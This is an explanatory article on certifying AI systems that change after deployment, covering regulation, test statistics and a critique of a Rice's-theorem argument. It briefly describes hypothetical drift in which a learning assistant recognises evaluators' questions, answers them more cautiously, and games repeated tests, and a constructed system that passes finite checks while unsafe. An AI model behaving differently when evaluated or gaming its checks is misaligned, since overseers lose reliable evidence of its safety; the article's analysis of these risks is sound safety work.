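# Can AI systems that keep changing their behaviour be certified safe?

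## What a safety certificate says and how an AI system can change

In safety certification, an independent assessor examines a product, service or organisation and states that it meets a requirement. Regulators and buyers have long relied on certification for aircraft, lifts and medical devices, and they have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The evidence behind a certificate comes from one version of a product at one time. This hardly matters for a lift, which changes little after inspection apart from wear. Many AI systems are less stable. Their makers update them, some learn from the people who use them, and some can rewrite parts of their own software. Mathematicians, engineers and regulators disagree about whether a certificate can be valid for such a system and, if so, for how long.

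### The parts of a certificate

Assessors in many industries use the vocabulary of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard from two international standards bodies. It defines certification as a third party's statement that a product has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no stake in the product as a user. (A provider that makes the same statement about its own product issues a "declaration".) A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, whether general or detailed, so a certificate does not cover hazards that the requirements leave out.

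Suppose an assessor certifies software that checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. The certificate needs five parts. The first is the version, say release 2.1 with a particular set of weights (the numbers set during training). The second is a requirement, for instance that the software misses at most one diseased eye in ten. The third is the operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, places and purposes the certificate covers. In this example, they are adults with diabetes, photographs from an older or a newer model of camera, and clinics where a nurse takes the picture. The fourth is the evidence, which might be a trial on patients whom specialists also examined. The fifth is the period of validity.

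The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, limits a certificate's validity to five years for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover, and to four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists. Both periods can be extended. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, the assessing body can suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct it. ISO and IEC use "surveillance" to mean repeating the assessment so that the statement stays valid.

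The claim behind a safety certificate is that the system meets the requirement in every use within the operating conditions, at any time until the certificate expires. The evidence is that one version met it in a sample of those uses before the assessor signed. Supporting the claim therefore requires an inference from the sample to all uses, which statisticians understand well, and another from the past to the future. For most products the second inference is so easy that nobody writes it down, because the product stays the same. The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes "verification", which confirms the truthfulness of claims about results already in hand, from "validation", which confirms only the plausibility of claims about an intended future use. A certificate for the next four years needs validation, and plausibility is harder to establish for a system that changes.

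### Safety, compliance and process

People use "certified" to make three claims. The first is that the system is safe. Engineers usually take this to mean "acceptably safe" for a stated context, and they argue for it in a document called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two. The second claim is that the system complies with a rule. For example, the AI Act defines conformity assessment as showing whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in one section of the Act (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VII*). The third claim is that the company designs, tests and monitors its products by a sound process.

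The retina software could fully comply with a regulation that doesn't cover glare from a new type of flash, and still miss diseased eyes because of that glare. A company with excellent procedures could release one bad version. A safe system could fail an assessment because it lacks the required paperwork.

Process claims are very common. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) notes that people most often associate certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which are both standards for how an organisation manages itself. Under the AI Act, third-party assessors examine both the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. But standards for the process side are further along. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only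 one published harmonised standard (one that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance), and it covers quality management. The rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A draft European quality standard, *prEN 18286*, explains "quality" as compliance with the Act's requirements on providers. A process claim based on that standard is therefore a claim of compliance, and it covers safety only as far as those requirements secure it.

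The distinction between certifying a company's process and certifying its product matters more once the product changes. The process can stay the same through fifty versions of the product, so a process certificate can remain valid throughout, but it is weak evidence that the version patients are using today is safe. Changing AI systems may already be able to obtain process certificates, but this does not show that the systems are safe.

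### What counts as fixed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines a "locked" model in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, because nobody can update its parameters or configuration. This definition covers both the model's behaviour and its internal workings, but the workings can change while the behaviour stays the same. For example, a maker may rewrite the code for speed without changing any output. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, instead defines a system as static from some moment onward if the function it computes stays the same, even if the program that computes it changes.

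An AI system's results can also vary while its design stays the same. A text from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, gives two exceptions to the rule that locked AI gives the same result for the same input. One is an algorithm with a random element. The other is a product whose user can adjust the operating point, the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Its example is software that screens for tuberculosis at airports.

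Language models normally draw each piece of text from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce several answers. A usable definition of a fixed system therefore has to compare distributions. Let $P_t(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the system gives output $y$ to input $x$ at time $t$. The system is fixed if $P_t(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x)$ for all inputs and outputs and for every $t$ in the certified period. Otherwise it is changing. For a system with no randomness, being fixed means that the same input always gives the same output during that period.

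The definition leaves the assessor to decide where the input ends and the system begins. For example, an assistant might keep notes about each user and read them before it answers. If the notes count as input, the assistant is fixed, and the assessor has to test it with a wide range of possible notes. If they count as part of the system, the assistant changes with every conversation. Either choice is defensible, but if the certificate doesn't state which one the assessor made, it is unclear what has been certified, and the maker could pick whichever reading suits the occasion.

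### What can change, and when

The weights are only one part of a language-model system that can change. The model runs inside a harness, which consists of the instructions, memory, tools and control software that turn a text predictor into a product. A new instruction or an extra tool can change behaviour considerably without retraining. Memory also changes through ordinary use, without anyone deciding to update it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document that the system retrieves from memory, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern that learning has written into the weights.

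The company that holds the certificate may not control these changes. As Lee and colleagues point out, many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. The version named on the certificate may then cease to exist without any action by the certificate's holder. (Even a frozen model, one whose weights nobody alters any longer, can behave differently in use from one month to the next.)

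The world around the system also changes. The FDA glossary defines data drift as change over time in the inputs that a deployed model receives, for instance because the patients, diseases or data collection methods are different. Drift can make a certificate's claim false even when the system is fixed in the strict sense above. Suppose the retina software misses 5% of diseased eyes in photographs from the newer camera and 30% in photographs from the older one. If 10% of the photographs come from the older camera, the software misses 7.5% overall, which is within the required limit of 10%. If that share rises to 40%, it misses 15%. Both cameras were within the operating conditions from the start, and the software still gives the same answer for any given photograph.

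A system's purpose can also change. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from 2019, sorts modifications by whether they affect performance, inputs or intended use. Its examples of changes to intended use include extending a product from adults to children and presenting its output as a definitive diagnosis rather than an aid to diagnosis. After such a change, the old certificate may still be true of the original use but not apply to the new one.

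The timing of a change matters as much as its content. The same FDA paper splits adaptation into two stages. First the algorithm learns, for example from new cases in its training database, and then the update happens when the new version goes into service. With separate releases, somebody can examine the new version between these stages. According to an FDA statement, makers of the products the agency had authorised up to then retrained locked algorithms at intervals and then checked each new version by hand. When a system learns during use, there is almost no time between the stages for such a check.

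The Oxford initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Many users who push back against a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant may gradually learn to refuse less, without an attack or any decision by its maker. After six months, the original test of its refusals would no longer describe the current model. The initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that current language models are largely static because models that learn new tasks tend to lose proficiency in old ones. The same tendency could also erase a model's safety training.

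Self-modification, in which a system changes its own weights, code, instructions or tools, goes further. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) accepts that some self-edits are just continual learning. But it argues that research on continual learning usually treats the learning mechanism as fixed or externally controlled, whereas a self-modifying agent may change its learning rule, what it can learn and how it chooses between possible changes. An assessor who has studied how such a system learns therefore cannot assume that it will keep learning that way.

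European law has not settled when such changes produce a different system. The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for systems that adapt after deployment, and the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) asks whether drift counts as foreseen if its bounds are known but its path is unpredictable, a question the Commission had not answered by then.

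### Narrow or general, fixed or changing

A narrow system performs one stated task under stated conditions. A general system can be used for an open-ended range of tasks that its maker has not listed. Some systems of each kind change and others do not.

| | Fixed | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Locked image classifier | Adaptive flight controller |
| **General** | Frozen language model | Agent that rewrites its own tools |

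The retina software is a locked image classifier. Watts, in the trade press, mentions a real example, an autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy that had US marketing authorisation at a time when the FDA had cleared only locked algorithms. An adaptive flight controller estimates in flight how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces and adjusts its commands, for instance after damage to a wing. The same movement of the stick may therefore produce a different command than it did an hour earlier, though the task stays the same. A frozen language model has stopped learning but will still attempt tasks as different as a contract, a diagnosis or a computer program. The agent in the last cell writes scripts, saves them and uses them in later jobs, so it changes even if the model inside it is frozen.

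Some papers merge the two questions. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats adaptivity as a stage on the way from narrow to general AI. That may be a fair account of how the field advances, but it is hard to place both the flight controller and the frozen language model on a single scale. Gumbau Mezquita relies on the merger to conclude that only narrow systems can have lasting certificates. The paper counts unrestricted self-modification as part of what makes a system general, so a system that stops changing is by definition no longer general. But the paper also explains generality by expressive power, roughly the ability to compute whatever a computer can, and under that definition the conclusion doesn't follow. A universal Turing machine, the textbook model of a programmable computer, can run any program even though the function it computes never changes.

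Medical regulators seem to treat adaptive models as a separate category from generative and autonomous ones. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, lists the three separately as types that may need extra consideration.

### Three questions

Must a system be fixed before anyone can certify it? Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* reports the regulator's version of the question: authorise only the version that the maker submitted, or an algorithm that can learn and adapt? The main positions are these:

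- Gumbau Mezquita holds that lasting certification by algorithm is possible only for systems that have stopped changing.
- The FDA's 2019 paper points towards a change plan, a list of permitted future changes, with tests for each, that the regulator approves along with the first version.
- *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) relies on an acceptance gate, a rule that decides whether to install a proposed change, and lets revisions from an untrusted source take effect only after separate logical and statistical checks.
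- The Oxford initiative raises the possibility of confining learning to one part of a system and keeping the part that secures safety stable.
- *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) favours continuous renewal, with a safety case that evidence from use can strengthen, challenge or overturn.

A change plan for retina software can list the changes and specify how to test each one against a single task, but it is much less clear what the tests would be for a general-purpose system whose uses nobody has listed.

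Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an assessor could in principle certify a finite general system, held fixed at one moment, by exhaustive search, but adds that in the worst case the search is far too large for anyone to carry out.

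## The case for certifying only systems that stay fixed

A test result is evidence about the version tested. If the maker of the retina software retrains it overnight, the certificate rests on a trial of the previous version, and nobody has any results for the new one. Supporters of the fixed-system position conclude that the certificate should end when the system changes, and that the next version should stay out of service until an assessor has tested it. This practical argument would hold even if Gumbau Mezquita's argument from computability failed.

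Makers can still improve their products under this rule by issuing a series of fixed versions and gathering evidence for each. The rule excludes only systems that change while in use.

The rule makes more sense for machine learning than for ordinary software. When a programmer edits conventional code, engineers can usually trace which requirements the edit affects and repeat the relevant tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that a neural network may consist of thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and nobody can link those weights to the requirements for the aircraft. After retraining, engineers therefore have little basis for saying which earlier test results still hold.

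### How many clean trials a version needs

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability $p$ on every use, and an assessor runs $n$ independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that gives a clean run only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

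Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the assessor needs about 47,000 in total. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 uses, which is ten times better than the requirement, has only a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

If the system changes every day and no evidence from earlier versions counts, the assessor needs 30,000 new trials a day, or about 11 million a year. If a specialist takes one minute to judge each result, a day's testing takes 500 hours of work, enough to occupy more than sixty people full time. Even if every version were ten times better than required, about one in four would fail the test. An assessor who can run only 1,000 trials a day can show only that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the permitted rate.

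Pooling trials from different days doesn't show that the current version is safe. If thirty daily versions each complete 1,000 trials without a failure, the combined 30,000 trials put a bound only on the average failure rate of the thirty versions. They can't rule out that twenty-nine versions were perfect and the current one fails almost three times in 1,000.

How much this matters depends on the requirement and on how hard each trial is to run. The retina software is allowed to miss one diseased eye in ten, and testing it on 29 diseased eyes without a miss would be enough to show that it meets that limit. A real trial would be larger and allow for some misses, because software that misses 5% of diseased eyes would get through 29 without a miss less than a quarter of the time. A computer can also send 30,000 prompts to a language model in a day and grade the answers itself if they are easy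 to check. Testing is a heavy burden when each trial needs a patient, a flight or an expert. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion uses would take three billion trials without a failure, so testing alone can't support that claim even for a fixed system.

The calculation has two weak points. It treats every test as independent, but ten photographs of the same eye are not ten independent trials. It also assumes that no evidence from yesterday's version carries over to today's, which is the strictest possible assumption and accounts for most of the daily testing burden.

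### The time between a change and its re-test

Re-testing takes time, so if a maker installs each change at once, the system runs without valid evidence that it is safe until the re-test ends. With an update every three months and a two-week re-test, that is about 15% of the time. With daily updates, it is all of the time, because the maker has already replaced the tested version by the time the test ends. The harm depends on how heavily people use the system. At 100,000 uses a day, a version that fails 1% of the time causes 14,000 failures during a two-week re-test.

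A system that learns while in use can get worse before anyone tests it. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a growing pool of hospital data and checked each new version before release. In the last round they deliberately corrupted 25,000 new cases, about half of the pool. The retrained model caught 43% of sepsis cases, down from 82% in the previous round, and the checks blocked its release. A system that learned directly from the same data would have been working at 43% until its next test. Because the corruption was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in a hospital.

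Holding back each new version until its test is over means that no version is used before it has been tested, but the old version stays in service for longer.

### Locked devices and medicine factories

Medical regulators have mostly kept to fixed versions. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that all AI devices on the US market were locked, and an FDA official said that November that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive devices. Afdideh and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that makers still generally lock medical AI once a regulator has authorised it. By then the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. It had also begun to approve plans for future changes, but a maker with a plan still has to validate each change before installing it.

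The rules for making medicines may become stricter than the rules for devices. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from an international group of medicines inspectorates, covers AI in manufacturing where an error could directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. It applies only to static models and rules out models that keep learning during use for these critical tasks. It also rules out models that might give different outputs for identical inputs, and lists large language models among the excluded systems. A frozen language model that samples its answers from an unchanging distribution is a fixed system in the sense used here, but the draft would exclude it from critical tasks because its outputs are random, not because it changes.

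The draft is more lenient on re-testing than the strict position. After any change to the model, the surrounding system or the physical objects that the model inspects, the manufacturer has to evaluate whether a new test is necessary. It can decide against one if it fully justifies the decision, so some old evidence can count. Other provisions are more demanding. Manufacturers need a way to detect unauthorised changes, and enough test data for every subgroup as well as for the whole. If the 1-in-10,000 requirement applied separately to two types of camera, the manufacturer would need 60,000 clean trials instead of 30,000.

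The final text may drop the exclusion of learning models. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked for the text to allow continuously learning models even in critical applications. *Good manufacturing practice*, a workshop notice from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), reports that a 2025 consultation suggested support for possibly allowing generative AI. EMA was still considering the results when it scheduled the workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked the invited experts how manufacturers should validate an adaptive model, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards. Those questions suggest that the agency had no agreed method for testing a model that keeps learning.

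### What aviation rules cover

The FAA roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which changes as it operates. An aircraft maker may collect data in service, retrain a learned system on the ground and issue an update, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often makers can update, and wants methods that match the amount of assurance work to the size of the revision.

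The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a system that learns in operation, so any assurance would have to cover the learning itself. The agency treats this as a research topic and says it may need new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA's roadmap, first released in August 2024 (FAA, 2024), covers aircraft and related systems in flight, and the agency intends to revise it. The roadmap gives makers no route to approval for learning in flight, but it doesn't ban it.

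In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers models that have finished learning and are frozen when approved. It excludes online learning, in which a model continues to learn in operation, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. It applies only to systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA presents the paper as an early view of future requirements, not definitive guidance.

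EASA planned to keep even frozen models out of the most critical functions. Aviation engineers assign each component a level from A to E based on the harm its failure could cause, with A for catastrophic failures. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA said it would at first accept no components containing items at level A or B. For models trained without labels, it would accept only level D, where the worst outcome is minor. A fixed version makes testing possible, but EASA did not think existing test methods were good enough for the most critical functions.

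EASA has since proposed two further texts. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and which EASA describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, an unofficial summary, these specifications exclude online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that work with explicit rules and knowledge) and advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during the operation. A maker can train a system by trial and error and freeze it before approval, so adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow learning in flight. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed both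 texts as proposals.

### Why evaluations of general models expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies the same reasoning to general systems. Developers of large language models train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. The initiative points out that freezing is easy to overlook, although the value of the evaluation depends on it. A government institute's report on a model is useful because the public gets the same model that the institute tested. If the weights continue to change in use, the public gets models that the institute never tested.

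The initiative describes other ways, besides the gradual loss of refusals, that its imaginary coding assistant could drift from the version evaluators tested. The assistant might learn about attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, and the original test would then understate its abilities. It might also come to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than those of ordinary users. Constant re-testing could make this worse, because the assistant would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer.

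Continual learning also makes it unclear when a model becomes a new version. According to the initiative, it could be after one million interactions or after ten million, because there is no natural boundary. This is a serious problem for certification, because a certificate has to name the version it covers.

These are thought experiments. The initiative writes that an evaluation of a learning model has a "half-life", but it doesn't measure how fast an evaluation goes out of date, so an assessor couldn't use the idea to schedule the next test. Its strongest point is the logical one that the old report describes a different model, but only a new test can show how much the model has changed.

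The initiative wrote in January 2026 that deployed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI did not learn from their conversations with users, and it expected continual learning at scale to be "pretty far" off by AI standards. It added that the public knows little about how often companies update their models, so an outsider can't easily confirm that a model has stayed the same between announced releases. Later that year, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) reported in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that makers of humanoid robots also typically train the models in advance and then freeze them. In research on robots that do learn after deployment, they see a trend towards adding small, reversible modules instead of changing the main weights directly.

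### What locking costs

A locked system keeps its faults, even known ones. The Oxford initiative's coding assistant, if its training ended in January, has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake in a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times. Freezing a robot's software also doesn't stop its body from changing. Nguyen and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors and maintenance among the reasons a frozen robot can get worse over the years.

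The decline can also go unnoticed. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events in the FDA's database, involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The database collects individual incidents, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one. A short list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that a locked device still works as well as it did in its trial.

In one round of the sepsis experiment, the model in service failed on 100 cases with extremely distorted measurements, while the newly retrained candidate passed its checks. This seems to favour updating, but the checks used a fixed set of older cases, so they showed that the candidate had kept its earlier ability, not that it could handle the distorted data. In the round with 25,000 corrupted cases, both models failed, so a hospital could not have solved the problem by keeping the old version or installing the new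 one.

Whether to wait for a re-test depends on how bad the known fault is and how likely the repair is to go wrong. Suppose clinics photograph 1,000 diseased eyes a month with the older camera, and the retina software misses 300 of them. The maker has a repair that should reduce this to 50, so every month of re-testing costs 250 missed eyes. But a faulty repair might miss 800, which is 500 more than the current version. If $q$ is the probability that the repair is faulty, installing it at once leads to fewer expected misses when

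$$250\,(1-q) > 500\,q, \quad \text{that is, when } q < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Most makers would put $q$ well below a third, and on those figures the strict rule harms patients. Its defenders can reply that nobody knows $q$ before the test, and that buyers want a certificate so that they don't have to rely on the maker's estimate. And if a faulty update could bring down an aircraft, even a very small $q$ justifies waiting. The clinics could also stop using the software with the older camera until the re-test is over and send those photographs to specialists, which avoids both risks if there are enough specialists to read them.

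## The mathematical argument that no certificate survives self-modification

The practical case for fixed versions depends on the cost and length of testing. It would be much weaker if assessors could predict what an update would do. In a June 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can do this in general for systems that rewrite themselves without restriction, however much time and computing power the assessor has. The paper derives this from a theorem about computer programs that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

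### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

A program either halts, meaning that it finishes and gives an output, or runs for ever. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program will halt on that input. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year may halt later.

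Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If such an algorithm $D$ existed, a programmer could write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program and uses $D$ to predict whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input. $G$ would then run forever if $D$ predicted that the program halts, and halt if $D$ predicted that it runs forever. When $G$ received its own code, it would do the opposite of what $D$ predicted, so $D$ would be wrong about $G$ and therefore cannot exist.

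Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Every program is a finite text, so mathematicians can number them all. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program number $x$ computes, which is undefined at any input where the program never halts. Let $P$ be a property of these functions, such as "the output at input 0 is 0", that does not depend on how a program's code is written. $P$ must also be non-trivial, meaning that some of the functions have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide for every $x$ whether $\varphi_x$ has $P$.

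The proof shows that an algorithm for $P$ would also solve the halting problem. Mathematicians call this a reduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* defines as a computable translation of one question into another that has the same answer. Suppose that a program that never halts on any input lacks $P$. (If it has $P$, the proof uses the opposite property.) Choose some program $q$ that has $P$. To find out whether a program $M$ halts on input $w$, write a new program that does the following with any input $y$:

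1. It runs $M$ on $w$ and ignores $y$.
2. If that run ends, it computes $q(y)$ and outputs the result.

If $M$ halts on $w$, the new program computes the same function as $q$, so it has $P$. If $M$ runs forever, the new program never reaches the second step and lacks $P$. An algorithm that could always decide whether the new program has $P$ could therefore decide whether $M$ halts on $w$, and no algorithm can do that for every $M$ and $w$.

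This is a limit on general methods. Keller (2006) stresses in *Notes on Effective Computability* that the halting problem is about building a single algorithm that determines, for every machine, whether it halts, not about answering that question for one specific machine. A particular program may be easy to judge. For example, anyone can prove that a program consisting only of the instruction "output 0" outputs 0.

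Other programs are short but still very hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass any test an assessor could feasibly run.

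### How the theorem applies to updates

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that takes the number of the current program and returns the number of the next one. The system starts as $x_0$, becomes $x_1 = \Phi(x_0)$, then $x_2 = \Phi(x_1)$, and so on. $\Phi$ can be any computable rule that always returns an answer. The safety property $P$ stays the same, because every version would pass a criterion that changed with the system. An assessor can renew the certificate after each step, but Gumbau Mezquita asks whether anyone can know before a step that the next version will be safe.

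Theorem 7 of the paper needs some conditions on the update rule:

- If two programs compute the same function, their next versions must also compute the same function as each other.
- A program that never gives any output must count as unsafe, and must still be unsafe after the update.
- The update must make at least one safe program unsafe.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status. "Preserves" here means that the versions before and after the update are either both safe or both unsafe:

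$$\varphi_x \in P \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in P$$

The first condition makes "has the same status before and after the update" a property of the function a program computes. This property is non-trivial, because the program that never gives an output has it, being unsafe both times, while the safe program that becomes unsafe does not. Rice's theorem therefore applies. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as Rice's theorem applied "one level up", to the preservation of safety instead of safety itself.

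The proof is correct, but its conditions exclude many real systems. Two neural networks can compute the same function with different weights, and the same training step can then change them in different ways, which breaks the first condition. The rule $\Phi$ also takes no outside input, so it doesn't describe a coding assistant that learns from its users' corrections, because the assistant's next version depends on what people will type next week. An assessor can't predict this input either, though not because of Rice's theorem.

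Under Corollary 4, no algorithm can decide whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update, and a lasting certificate is possible only once a system has stopped changing what it computes. Gumbau Mezquita calls such systems narrow and concludes that only narrow AI can be certified safe for ever.

### The gap between the theorem and the corollary

The corollary doesn't follow from the theorem, and an example in the paper shows why. The example is an update rule that meets all the conditions of Theorem 7, and Gumbau Mezquita uses it to show that such rules exist. In it, a system is safe if it gives an output on every input. The update keeps the system's output on input 0 and makes it run for ever on every input from 1 up. After the update, a program that never gave any output still gives none, and a program that repeats its input goes from safe to unsafe.

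Whatever known-safe system an assessor starts with, its next version gives an output only at 0, so it is unsafe. An algorithm that always answers "no" when asked whether the next version will be safe is therefore right every time, although according to the corollary no algorithm could be.

Theorem 7 still holds for this example because it covers systems whose present safety is unknown. Since the next version is always unsafe, the update preserves a system's status exactly when the present version is also unsafe. Deciding whether the update preserves the status therefore means deciding whether the present version is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out. That is the only difficulty, and a valid certificate removes it by establishing that the present version is safe.

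A method for predicting the next version of a safe system has to work only for systems already known to be safe, and it may give any answer for the rest. The paper's proof of the corollary wrongly assumes that such a method would also decide the question in Theorem 7 for every system.

### An update that no algorithm can predict

For some other update rules, the first part of the corollary is true. Let $f$ be the function that the present version computes, and let the system be safe if $f(0) = 0$. It may help to think of input 0 as an emergency stop, output 0 as stopping, and input 1 as a background job. The update produces a new version $g$ that finishes the background job before it obeys the stop command:

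$$g(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(1) \text{ halts} \\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad g(n) = f(n) \ \text{ for } n \geq 1$$

This rule meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. The new version depends only on the function $f$, a program with no outputs continues to have none, and a safe system whose background job never ends becomes unsafe.

For any program $M$ and input $w$, we can build a system that outputs 0 immediately on every input except 1. On input 1, it first runs $M$ on $w$ and then outputs 0. Anyone who reads the code can see that $f(0) = 0$, so the present version can rightly be certified safe. After the update, $g(0) = 0$ exactly when $M$ halts on $w$. Knowing that the present version is safe doesn't help the assessor here, because an algorithm that could predict the safety of the next version for every system built this way would solve the halting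 problem.

The corrected claim is that for some update rules, no algorithm can correctly predict for every safe system whether the next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita claims this for every rule that meets the conditions of Theorem 7, but the paper's own example refutes that broader claim. The corrected claim is weaker, but it still means that an assessor given an arbitrary self-modifying system with an arbitrary update rule can't rely on any general procedure to predict whether the next version will be safe.

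### A system that changes for ever and stays safe

The second part of the corollary fails too. A counterexample uses the same definition of safety, $f(0) = 0$, and an update that adds 1 to the output at input 1 and changes nothing else. If the system starts with $f(1) = 0$, its later versions output 1, 2, 3 and so on at that input, so it never stops changing, but its emergency stop works the same way in every version.

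An assessor who has checked $f(0) = 0$ once and read the update rule can issue this system a certificate that never expires. The first version is safe and every update preserves $f(0)$, so by induction every later version is safe. Programmers use the word "invariant" for a property that every step preserves. A single proof about the update rule covers every version here, although Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of certificates, one for each version, never adds up to a certificate of lasting safety.

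A defender of the corollary could object that this rule never makes a safe system unsafe, so it falls outside the conditions of Theorem 7. The rule meets all the conditions if the update also makes the stop command wait for the job at input 2, so that the new version gives $f(0)$ at input 0 only if $f(2)$ halts. Some safe systems then become unsafe. But a system that starts with $f(0) = f(1) = f(2) = 0$ still remains safe forever while its output at input 1 keeps growing, and an assessor can prove this by the same induction.

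| What the update does | Next version of a safe system | Can one algorithm predict this for all safe systems? | Does the system stop changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every output except $f(0)$ | Always unsafe | Yes | Yes, after one update |
| Makes $f(0)$ wait for $f(1)$ | Safe only if $f(1)$ halts | No | Yes, after at most one update |
| Adds 1 to $f(1)$ | Always safe | Yes | No, if $f(1)$ halts |

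The last column fits poorly with the paper's conclusion. The unpredictable system changes at most once, since $g(1)$ equals $f(1)$ and so a second update produces $g$ again, while the system that never stops changing is easy to certify. Whether the updates ever end matters less than how they affect the outputs that safety depends on.

Gumbau Mezquita also holds fixed and changing systems to different standards, accepting a method that works on one given finite system at a time for fixed systems but requiring one algorithm that works on all changing systems. Rice's theorem would also rule out a method that had to work on every possible fixed program. If an assessor has to judge only one named system together with its update rule, some changing systems pass, as the last row of the table shows. In the paper's model, a self-modifying system and its update rule can be written as one larger program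 that never changes, so it would be surprising if self-modification alone made certification impossible.

The word "narrow" in the paper's conclusion comes from its definition of generality, which includes self-modification, not from Theorem 7. A frozen language model isn't general in that sense. Theorem 7 gives no reason to doubt that a certificate for such a model could last, because the model has no updates that could make it unsafe.

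### Checks that look at a finite number of inputs

Most assessors test systems instead of proving theorems about them. Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 9 concerns checks that inspect a system's outputs on a finite set of inputs after each update. The set may change or grow between versions. The theorem covers every such check that is "faithful", meaning that it approves a system whenever all the outputs it inspects are correct.

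For any such check, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a self-modifying system that passes after every update but is unsafe the whole time. Each version gives correct outputs on the inputs in its own test and wrong outputs on all others. If the assessor tests inputs 0 to 1,000 after the thousandth update, the system answers all of them correctly and fails on every input from 1,001 upwards. After the next update, the assessor adds 1,001 to the test, and the new version answers it correctly but fails from 1,002 upwards.

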